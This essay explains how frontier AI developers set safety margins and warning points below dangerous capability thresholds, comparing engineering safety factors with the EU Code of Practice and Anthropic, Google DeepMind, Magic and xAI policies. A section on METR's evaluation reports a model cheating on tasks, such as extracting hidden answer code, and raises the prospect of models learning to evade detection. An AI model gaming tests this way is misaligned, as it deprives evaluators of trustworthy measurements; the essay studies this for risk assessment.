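# Setting safety margins by expert judgement in frontier AI development

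## What a safety margin is, and when it has to rest on judgement

In frontier AI development, a safety margin is the distance a developer deliberately keeps between a model's assessed state and the point at which its risk would be unacceptable. Some company policies call it a safety buffer. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The risks are large, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A developer wants to act before the risk becomes unacceptable, because protections take time to build and a model already in wide use is hard to withdraw.

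To act early, developers need some idea of how far away the danger is. They often can't measure this reliably, so they set the margin by judgement. A margin is qualitative when developers justify it with reasons and expert judgement, without a calibrated number for its size. For example, a developer might tighten its protections as soon as a model passes a test much easier than the dangerous task. Experts can disagree about how much easier the test should be, but some answers have better support than others.

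The idea comes from engineering, where margins usually do have numbers.

### The engineering safety factor

A safety factor is the load at which a structure would fail, divided by the load that engineers expect it to carry. A rope that breaks at 10 tonnes and is expected to lift 2 tonnes has a safety factor of 5. The factor has no units because both loads are measured in tonnes.

Designers usually work in the other direction, from a required factor to a permitted load. Civil Engineering Source (2026), the news site of the American Society of Civil Engineers, gives the factors for steel as 1.67 against yielding (permanent stretching) and 2.00 against rupture. Take a steel hanger that yields at 80 tonnes and ruptures at 100. Dividing 80 by 1.67 gives about 48 tonnes, and dividing 100 by 2.00 gives 50. The designer permits the smaller load, 48 tonnes, because the hanger has to be safe against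 both yielding and rupture.

A margin can also be a difference, such as the minimum distance that controllers keep between aircraft (Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*). When people in AI speak of a margin, they usually mean something like this, a gap between where the model is and where it must not go. But to calculate a difference, we have to measure both quantities in the same unit, as we do for a ratio.

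Why add a factor at all, if the engineer can calculate when the structure will break? Hansson lists five sources of failure that the factor is there to cover:

- loads higher than anyone foresaw
- material worse than anyone foresaw
- an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- a way of failing that nobody knew about
- human error, for example in the design

Statistics can partly help with loads and materials. Hansson notes that test data on a material are often not enough to determine which of two probability curves describes its strength. The curves are similar in the middle but can differ enormously at the extremes, and extreme values are what cause structures to fail. Statistics hardly help with the other three items, which concern mistakes in the theory or in its use. Hansson argues that it is hard to see how anyone could adjust a calculation for the possibility that the calculation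 itself is wrong.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, along with a risk analysis in which lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. Based on those figures, the ship should not carry lifeboats. Hansson argues that a good engineer would include them anyway, because the figures may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster.

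Engineers can also use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of failure directly. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, compared it with safety factors and concluded that the two complement each other. Probabilistic assessment is good for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves, but safety factors remain indispensable for dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate. Most of the dangers that worry AI developers seem to be of that kind.

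Not every engineer would accept Hansson's list. A set of NASA slides on the agency's factor of 1.5 for flight structures states that the factor does not cover modelling errors, poor design or variation in materials. NASA assumes competent analysis, sets separate statistical criteria for materials and relies on quality assurance to catch manufacturing errors. This limit is reasonable, because a margin meant to cover everything soon becomes an excuse for weak analysis. But NASA can limit its margin this way because it has those other controls. AI testing is young and has few equivalents, so an AI developer's margin ends up covering errors that an aerospace engineer would catch by other means.

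Numerical safety factors also rest on judgement. *Factors of safety (2025)*, an engineer's essay, says that for most of history engineers chose their factors by "experience". A long run of success is a reason to keep a factor, but it also tempts engineers to reduce it. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes a clearer case from toxicology. In 1954 two toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed a way to set the acceptable daily intake of a food additive: take the highest tested dose that did no harm to laboratory animals and divide it by 100. Regulators still widely use the factor of 100, which is now usually explained as a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and people, times another 10 for the differences among people. But the relation between dose and harm at very low doses is always unknown, as Hansson points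 out, so nobody can tell exactly how much safety dividing by 100 provides.

*Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* classes these rules as methods for reaching a decision, not as standards for what makes the decision right. People use them because they are simple, and because the decision cannot be delayed or nobody is willing to delay it. Safety reserves also have disadvantages. In Hansson's example, a tree with a thick trunk survives storms but loses light to taller, thinner neighbours.

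### Why the ratio does not carry over to AI

An example shows what goes wrong with the fraction in AI. Suppose the worry is that a model will help somebody produce a dangerous virus. Developers call a person or group who might misuse the model a threat actor, and they describe threat actors by their skill, money, time and access. A lone novice and a well-funded state laboratory are different threat actors, and the same model may help one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

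Uplift is how much a model improves a threat actor's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that only repeats what any search engine would find gives no uplift, even if its output looks alarming.

Developers need to act before uplift is observed in the world, so they write down a capability threshold, which describes a model ability that they say calls for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering for misuse, restricting access, or protecting its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) against theft. To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, a developer runs capability evaluations. These are tests of what the model can do, usually on tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity so that nobody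 has to carry it out.

A developer can't divide the strength of an AI system's safeguards by the load on them, because no unit fits both. The load would have to be something like the efforts of all the threat actors who might turn up, with their various skills and budgets. The strength would be the safeguards' resistance, which a tester might report as the number of hours it took to get past them. The developer can't find a margin by subtracting a test result from a threshold either, because the result is a percentage of correct answers and the threshold is a sentence in a policy document.

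A test score also has no known relation to harm, so AI developers have no equivalent of the animal data that toxicologists divide by 100. A model that answers 80% of a set of virology questions is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that answers 40%. It might be no more dangerous if novices are held back by a lack of laboratory skill, or far more dangerous if the extra answers include the step where everybody gets stuck.

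Two further differences make a margin harder to set for AI than for a building. People can add to a model's abilities after testing, with better prompts, software tools or more training, whereas steel does not get stronger after it is inspected. And the people who write building codes can draw on a long record of structures that stood or fell, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to set a safety factor. Some policies do put a figure on the gap, in units of training computation, but that is only a loose measure of what a model can do.

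### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

European regulators have written a safety margin into an official text without settling how large it should be. The text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its chapter on safety and security concerns only the small number of providers of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. The wording is available in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

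Under Measure 4.1, a company that signs the Code normally defines tiers for each serious risk. It must define them in terms of what models can do, they must be measurable, and at least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. The company then decides whether the model's risk is acceptable, and in doing so it must include a safety margin. The margin has to be appropriate for the risk, and it has to allow for uncertainty in three places:

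- The sources of the risk may change. The Code's example is a model whose capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be flawed. One example is under-elicitation, which means testing that shows less ability than the model has or than others could bring out. Another is the track record of similar assessments in the past.
- The safeguards may fail, because somebody circumvents them, switches them off or subverts them.

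Measure 4.1 covers much of the same ground as Hansson's list. Improvement after testing resembles the unforeseen load, a safeguard that fails resembles bad steel, and under-elicitation fits with imperfect theory and human error. The failure that nobody knew about has no named counterpart in Measure 4.1. However, Measure 3.2 calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, which is perhaps as close as a rule can come to covering such a failure.

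The Code does not prescribe a size for the margin or a method for calculating it. Measure 3.4 requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. A company may give a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". This is in some tension with Measure 4.1, which requires measurable tiers. A company can measure a model's test results precisely and still be able to describe the resulting risk only in words, so the margin has to account for the gap between the two.

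The Code requires reasons instead of a number. Under Measure 7.2, a company must give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including details of the margin, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company that wrote only "we left an adequate margin" would not meet this requirement.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write technical standards, describes a safety margin as an acceptable distance between the current model and a plausible version of it with dangerous capabilities. Developers can track that distance by testing the model on components of the dangerous task, or on stand-in tasks of varying difficulty. A wide margin will be out of reach if the model is already close to the threshold, and for such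 cases the catalogue draws on practice in other industries. Margins for physical structures can be very conservative, with safety factors of 4 or more for fasteners on critical structures. Where that is impractical, engineers inspect more often and add process controls. They can also use a lower factor if they assume the worst about the conditions the structure will face.

Both substitutes carry over to AI, but each has a weakness. More frequent inspection would mean running capability evaluations more often, during training and after release. That helps when a model changes between tests, but it does little when the test can't detect the ability in question. An inspector checking a bolt for cracks, by contrast, has some assurance that cracks can be seen. Worst-case assumptions do help with flawed tests. For example, a developer can assume that a threat actor will get more out of the model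 than the developer's own testers did. But such assumptions have no natural stopping point, so somebody has to decide how bad the worst case is, and that requires the judgement the developer hoped to avoid.

Gipiškis and colleagues list qualitative assessment as a legitimate measure where it is not feasible to obtain quantities. They call deciding whether a risk is acceptable arguably the hardest step, because it mixes technical and moral judgement, and they hold that a company's safety team or management should not settle the moral part alone.

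### When a number can carry the margin

Developers still have many metrics, and some are more trustworthy than others. A metric should meet three conditions before a developer bases a safety margin on it. Higher scores should correspond to greater danger. The metric should still separate the best models from one another, which it cannot do once they all score near the top or all near the bottom. And the result should hold up under reasonable changes in scoring. A metric that fails one of these conditions can still be useful evidence, but a developer cannot use it to measure how far a model is from being dangerous.

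Two results from 2026 show how demanding this is. Both come from careful teams who were frank about the limits of their own figures.

METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026, METR reported that it could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public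 model it had tested with the same basic software set-up.

The horizon then depended on what the graders did with those attempts.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

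The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same model and the same runs. None of the three treatments is absurd. Counting a rule-breaking attempt as a failure makes sense because the model has not done the task. But a model that can find a hidden answer has shown some skill, which a safety assessor may want to know about. Discarding the attempts avoids this judgement, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

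The time horizon had also become much less useful for distinguishing between the best models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. A horizon of 71 or 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation far past the longest task. Transformer also showed that the ranking depends on the scoring. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, and behind another, Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. An assessor could not have told from the horizon even whether GPT-5.6 Sol was the most capable model yet.

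It is harder to say whether the horizon tracks the harm. One fear is that a model could automate AI research itself, which plausibly involves long software tasks, but nobody knows what length of horizon corresponds to an unacceptable risk. The cheating rate is an even poorer guide. METR took some reassurance from the fact that the misbehaviour was overt and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. A much lower rate of detected cheating in future models could be good news, but it could also make METR more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.

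METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement, but it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This qualitative judgement is probably reasonable, but it relies on the developer's data, and an argument from the trend is weakest when a model has jumped ahead of the trend, which is the case that matters most. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the post and could legally have blocked conclusions that drew on non-public information. METR reports that the review changed no conclusions, and it asks readers not to treat the evaluation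 as robust formal oversight.

The same metric was more useful in an earlier evaluation. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. That range was also wide, but even its top was under six hours, well within the span of the tasks. Any value in the range would have led to the same decision, and METR could cite the estimate in support of its finding that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement.

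The second result comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study that measured uplift directly. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them access to a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading AI models of the time, with the companies' safety classifiers off, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Without being taught any biology, participants worked on five tasks that together model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The staff who graded the samples did not know who had used AI.

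The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that is not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to estimate how AI affects success on a typical task of this kind. Their best estimate was a 1.42-fold improvement, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62. That range includes both the possibility that AI hinders people and the possibility that it more than doubles their success.

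The trial tracks the harm far better than a set of exam questions does, because it recorded how well people carried out practical tasks. Models that beat experts on written biology tests did not give these novices the skills of a virologist, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The trial still matches real misuse only loosely, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

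The trial was less able to detect differences. About 5% of people in each group finished, so nearly everyone was at the bottom of the scale. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The trial also could not compare models, because participants switched freely among three companies' products. The models dated from mid-2025 and would be several generations old by the time a developer in late 2026 might want to cite the result.

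The result here also depends on the scoring method. The group with AI did slightly worse on completing the core tasks. When Hong and colleagues instead measured progress through the individual steps, that group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. On cell culture alone, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. It became significant when they included only people who had attended nearly all the sessions.

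Suppose a developer had set its capability threshold at a doubling of a novice's chance of success on such a task. The range from 0.74 to 2.62 includes values above and below two, so the trial cannot show whether the models of 2025 reached that threshold. It does show that an average improvement much beyond 2.6 times is unlikely for similar participants using similar models, which nobody could have concluded from written tests. A developer whose newer model is clearly stronger has to judge how far this rough upper limit still applies.

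Expert judgement did not do well in this trial either. When planning it, Hong and colleagues assumed that 40.4% of the people with AI and 18.8% of those without it would complete the core tasks. In a companion study, subject specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) expected 27.0% and 12.0%. Both forecasts for the group with AI were more than five times the actual rate. The planners underestimated novices on cell culture, expecting them to struggle without a teacher to show them sterile technique. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at it.

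## Placing warning points below the dangerous level

A warning point is a test result or other sign, set below a capability threshold, that triggers action before a model reaches the threshold. A developer who can't measure how far a model is from a dangerous ability can still set a warning point by picking an easier ability that should appear first. Developers do best to choose the warning point before testing begins, because a team that has already seen a model's scores and has a launch date will be tempted to choose a point the model has not passed.

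### Choosing the easier ability

Placing a warning point starts with describing the dangerous ability clearly enough for people to agree on whether a model has it. One example in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic worried that such a model could speed up AI research so much that the company could no longer assess new risks in time.

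The next step is to list easier abilities that the dangerous one depends on. A researcher has to write working code, run experiments, find out why they failed and decide what to try next. From this list, the developer picks an ability that it can test and that should appear early enough to leave time to respond. Anthropic picked software engineering and set a checkpoint at a model that could complete a wide range of tasks without help, each of which would take a person two to eight hours.

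A model that can't do an afternoon's work can't replace someone whose projects last weeks, so Anthropic considered failure at the checkpoint sufficient to rule out the threshold, meaning to show with enough confidence that a model had not reached it. Once a model passed the checkpoint, Anthropic would begin testing for the full ability. It also aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, by then.

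A developer can also vary who the model helps, rather than the task. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes Microsoft's scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model rates "medium" if it gives some help to an expert developing a known weapon, "high" if it gives meaningful help to someone with, for example, a science degree, and "critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers for a person with little skill. A developer could treat "medium" as a warning that "high" is near. However, a model might not reach "medium" first, because an expert may gain little from a model that would help a student a great deal.

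Using a warning point means assuming that models will gain the easier ability before the dangerous one. The assumption is strong when the dangerous ability contains the easier one, as a week of independent research contains many afternoons of work. It is weaker when the two are only related. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, sterile technique stopped fewer novices than the planners had expected. A developer that had made "can teach sterile technique" its warning point would have been monitoring a smaller obstacle than it thought.

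One remedy is to use several warning points, with quick tests first. METR drafted an example policy with a general capability threshold and "pre-hazard thresholds", which come before its thresholds for hazardous capabilities. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) described a similar sequence within a single assessment, which might start with a simple multiple-choice test and move on to slower, more thorough tests only if the model did well.

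### How much warning is enough

A warning is useful only if the developer has time to act on it. The time from the warning to the danger must exceed the time needed to test more closely, decide what to do and install safeguards. Because developers test at intervals, a model may cross the warning point the day after a test, and nobody will know until the next one. Counting from the moment of crossing, the condition is:

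time until the danger > wait for the next test + closer testing + decision + installing safeguards

A developer can estimate the right-hand side from its own records, since it has run tests and built safeguards before. For example, under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. The left-hand side is a forecast of how fast future models will improve. Even a developer with excellent tests therefore has to predict the pace of progress, and it can get this wrong even if it has assessed its current model correctly.

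The developer can also gain time by pausing. If it stops training when the model reaches the warning point, and the model is still only inside the company, the model gets no closer to the dangerous level during the pause. Pausing works less well for a model that is already on sale, because users keep finding better ways to use it. Pausing also doesn't stop competitors from developing their own models. A developer that is unwilling to pause needs an earlier warning point than one that is willing.

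If a company trains a model far bigger than its last one without testing along the way, the first test may show that the model has already passed both the warning point and the dangerous level. Scheduling tests only by months elapsed does not prevent this, so some companies have also scheduled them by the amount of computation used in training.

### Anthropic's six-fold buffer

In 2023 Anthropic quantified the gap between the warning point and the dangerous level in terms of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a company doubles its computation and better algorithms make each unit three times as productive, its effective compute grows six-fold.

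Anthropic aimed for tests that would trigger six-fold below the level of concern. It planned to test after every four-fold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and also every three months to catch improvements from better tools and fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a finished model). Anthropic made the six-fold buffer larger than the four-fold test interval so that training could safely continue during testing.

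Suppose the warning point is at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger is at 6. Anthropic tests a model at just under 1 unit, the test does not trigger, and training continues. The next test, at just under 4 units, does trigger. Effective compute can then grow only about another 1.5-fold (6 ÷ 4) before the model is dangerous.

If effective compute grows ten-fold a year, a 1.5-fold reserve lasts about 64 days. The ten-fold rate is an assumption, but it is close to an illustration in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where three times the computation and three times the algorithmic efficiency give nine-fold growth. Anthropic adds that progress at double that rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year. The reserve would then last about 34 days.

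The reserve can be even shorter within a single training run. A hypothetical run that uses computation at a constant rate and reaches 4 units after 80 days would reach 6 units only 40 days later. With steady ten-fold growth a year, by contrast, a four-fold increase takes about seven months, so the three-month rule would have prompted a test well before the compute rule did. The compute rule mattered mainly for big runs, where a model can grow a great deal between scheduled tests.

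Two months, or 40 days, is a short time to build protections against weapons misuse and theft, but the 2023 plan did not depend on finishing by then because Anthropic had committed to pause. If a test triggered and the containment measures (mainly security for the model's weights) were ready, the company would activate them and continue training. If they were not ready, it would stop training and work out how dangerous the model was. If the model was already past the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

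The six-fold buffer was the weak part of the plan. To show that a test triggers that far below the dangerous level, a developer has to know how much effective compute a dangerous model takes, and nobody had built one. In an October 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic acknowledged the problem and said that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not confidently predict the distance, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but it accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

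### From a compute interval to regular reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the six-fold buffer with a requirement that the company make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If the company could not make that case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic would run a full assessment after a four-fold increase in effective compute, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, which was double the previous calendar interval.

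Anthropic gave two reasons in the change log of its current policy. Testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. The science of evaluation was also not mature enough to predict exactly what buffer a model needed. In place of the buffer, Anthropic asked its staff for informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual four-fold increase.

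Critics accepted that six months was tolerable for the models of 2024, but objected that when models are close to dangerous and progress is faster, a result from several months ago is poor evidence about the current model. They also pointed out that the new rule said when an assessment should start but set no firm deadline for finishing it.

If the six-fold buffer was real and effective compute grew steadily at ten-fold a year, three months of growth would raise effective compute about 1.8-fold. That would leave a 3.4-fold distance to the dangerous level, or a little over six months. Six months of growth would raise it about 3.2-fold, leaving a 1.9-fold distance, or a little over three months. Doubling the interval between tests would therefore roughly halve the time left to respond. Anthropic's reason for the change still has some merit, because a rushed test that misses an ability gives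 no warning.

The 2026 versions of Anthropic's policy no longer tie testing to effective compute or set a distance between the warning point and the dangerous level. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and its riskier internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also does so within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or misaligned behaviour. Each report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be about seven months old by the time the next report appears, unless a separate analysis has updated it.

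Anthropic says it "may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with lighter requirements. These would be warning points, but its policy does not set any.

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite by describing a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Larger laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. For the timing condition, this means that closer testing alone had taken longer than a model generation.

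Anthropic was right to drop a number it could not support, but the number had made one useful check possible. In 2023 an outsider could see that the buffer was larger than the test interval and ask whether the difference left enough time to respond. The 2026 policy gives no comparable figures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic has also dropped its general commitment to pause when safeguards are not ready. Anthropic says it remains free to pause, but without the commitment an early warning matters more than it did in 2023.

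### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability thresholds called "critical capability levels", each defined as the minimal set of abilities a model needs to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths. When it introduced the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) promised "early warning evaluations", run often enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level. It originally aimed to run them after every six-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In later versions it committed only to regular testing.

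The warning point is the "alert threshold", a test result indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. If Google DeepMind tests less often, it has to lower the threshold, because a model can improve more between rounds. But the definition doesn't account for the time needed to build safeguards, so an alert could come early enough for another round of testing and still too late for the company to build them.

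In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind planned to pause further deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise warning tests, if a model reached the alert before safeguards were ready. More precise tests can expose a false alarm, but they take time, and a developer that keeps refining its tests after each alert uses up the margin that the alert was meant to protect.

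Several Gemini models have reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity. The first seems to have been Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a model that crossed the alert threshold for "Cyber Uplift Level 1" without reaching the level itself. Gemini 3 Pro followed in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. According to Google's model card, as quoted by the website ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro but still fell short of the critical level. Google continued to apply safeguards in this area.

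An alert means only that a model *may* reach the critical level soon, so three alerts without a crossing do not show that Google DeepMind made a mistake. It might have placed the alert cautiously, which is the safer way to err. But once a model has triggered the alert, further progress toward the critical level doesn't change its formal status. Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer to that level than its predecessor but had the same status. To track progress between the alert and the critical level, a developer needs a second warning point closer to the critical level, or a score that it reports with each evaluation.

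In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, calls them an improvement. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though, the tracked and critical levels differ only in whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe", and careful assessors could disagree about which word fits a given model. The review also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

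### Benchmark scores at Magic and xAI

Most companies describe their thresholds in words, but METR names two, Magic and xAI, that rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Magic, which develops AI models for programming, uses a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If a model exceeds that score at the end of a training run, Magic commits to set up a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities before it releases the model or develops it much further. The results of those tests would then determine the safeguards.

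xAI's number does a different job. Under its 2025 framework, xAI's criterion for deploying a model is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things such as biological weapons. This is a limit on how often safeguards fail, and it applies however capable the model is. A weak model that answers every dangerous question badly would break the limit, while a very capable model that refuses 96% of the time would meet it. As a warning that dangerous ability is approaching, the answer rate is therefore of little use.

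Even with these numbers, the margin is still largely a matter of judgement, because nobody has shown that danger begins some known distance above 50% on LiveCodeBench. Magic had to judge that programming skill goes along with skill at cyberattacks or AI research, and that a score of 50% is early enough for a warning. xAI had to judge what a 5% failure rate means. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, somebody who tried 20 differently worded requests would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

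A company can commit to a number in advance more easily than to a verbal threshold such as "meaningful help". Outsiders can also check more easily whether a model has passed it, and staff have less room to reinterpret it in the week before a launch. But a company may keep following the number after it has stopped being informative, for example once the benchmark's answers have leaked into training data. A number works best as a warning point if the company also writes down why it chose that value and what would lead it to choose another.

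### One milestone under two trends

An invented example shows how much the timing condition depends on the forecast. Suppose a developer judges that a model becomes dangerous at a 50% time horizon of 32 hours and places its warning point at 8 hours. Judging from past experience, it needs 210 days to test more closely, decide what to do and install safeguards.

Going from 8 hours to 32 takes two doublings, so the developer needs to know how long a doubling takes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 89 days since 2024, 131 days since 2023 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Other analyses from 2026 give about four months, including Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The Institute's figure is for METR's horizon at an 80% success rate,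 so it may not transfer exactly.

| Trend assumed | One doubling | From 8 to 32 hours | Compared with 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 178 days | 32 days too short |
| Later analyses from 2026 | about 4 months | about 243 days | about 33 days to spare |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 262 days | 52 days to spare |
| METR, since 2019 | about 196 days | about 392 days | about 182 days to spare |

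The same 8-hour milestone leaves too little time to finish safeguards on the fastest trend, but enough on the others. None of the four trends is unreasonable. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, so the 89-day figure may be somewhat too fast. But if a developer plans for a four-month doubling time and the actual one is 89 days, it will finish its safeguards a month after its models reach the dangerous level. Planning for 89 days would only make the safeguards early if progress turned out to be slower. This is a good reason to plan for the fastest trend that the evidence supports.

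On the 89-day trend, 210 days is about 2.4 doublings, so the warning point must move down from 8 hours to about 6.2. This assumes that the developer notices the crossing at once. If it tests every three months, it may lose another 91 days, and the warning point must then be about 3.1 hours on the 89-day trend and about 5.8 hours even on the four-month trend. Checking only the two doublings against the 210 days would miss this testing delay.

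The measurement is also uncertain. The top of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was more than twice its central estimate. If an 8-hour estimate were equally uncertain, the true horizon could be over 17 hours, in which case more than half of the time to respond would already be gone. The developer could allow for this by acting when the top of the range, rather than the central estimate, reaches 8 hours.

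The 32-hour dangerous level is a guess, and setting the warning point further below it also gives some protection if the guess is too high. If the danger begins at 16 hours, a warning at 8 hours leaves one doubling, while a warning at 3 hours leaves more than two.

### Trigger points and timelines in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice covers both sides of the timing condition in separate places. Under Measure 1.2, companies run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, wider user access, more computation when the model is in use, or new abilities to act, such as access to tools. If the results are worrying, the company has to assess the model more broadly or more deeply.

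A trigger point in the Code is an occasion for testing, like Anthropic's four-fold interval, whereas a warning point is a test result that calls for action. A company could test at every trigger point without having decided what a given result would mean. Measure 1.1 partly closes that gap by requiring the company to explain and justify its trigger points and to describe the safeguards it would need at each tier of risk.

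Measure 1.1 also requires a company to estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other companies. It also has to set out its assumptions and uncertainties.

The EU's AI Office could use the date for the next tier and the list of safeguards needed there to ask whether the company can install those safeguards in time. The Code does not directly require the company to show this. A developer could also state in its framework how many days it expects to need after a warning to get the safeguards working. The example of the 8-hour milestone shows that this number can be enough to reveal that a warning point is too late.

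### The cost of warning too early

Late warnings are dangerous, but placing every warning point very low also has drawbacks, most obviously delay. A developer that pauses at a false alarm holds back a useful product, and its specialists spend weeks investigating a model that was never close to dangerous. Frequent testing has a similar drawback. Anthropic found that testing every three months took time away from improving the tests.

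False alarms also change how people treat the next alarm. Anthropic's 2023 policy partly allowed for false alarms. If the company found that a test had triggered too early and the model was not close to the danger, it would build new tests and update the policy before it resumed training. That is sensible if the test was too easy. But Anthropic loses money while training is on hold, and it also decides whether the alarm was false. Critics complained that such a clause let Anthropic declare a limit safe to cross after a model had crossed it.

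The more costly the required response, the stronger a developer's incentive not to declare that a model has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting its policy in 2026. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This does not show that Anthropic ever suppressed a warning, and the company says that it put the safeguards in place in the ambiguous cases it has described. But any developer faces the same incentive, and it is strongest when the evidence is unclear.

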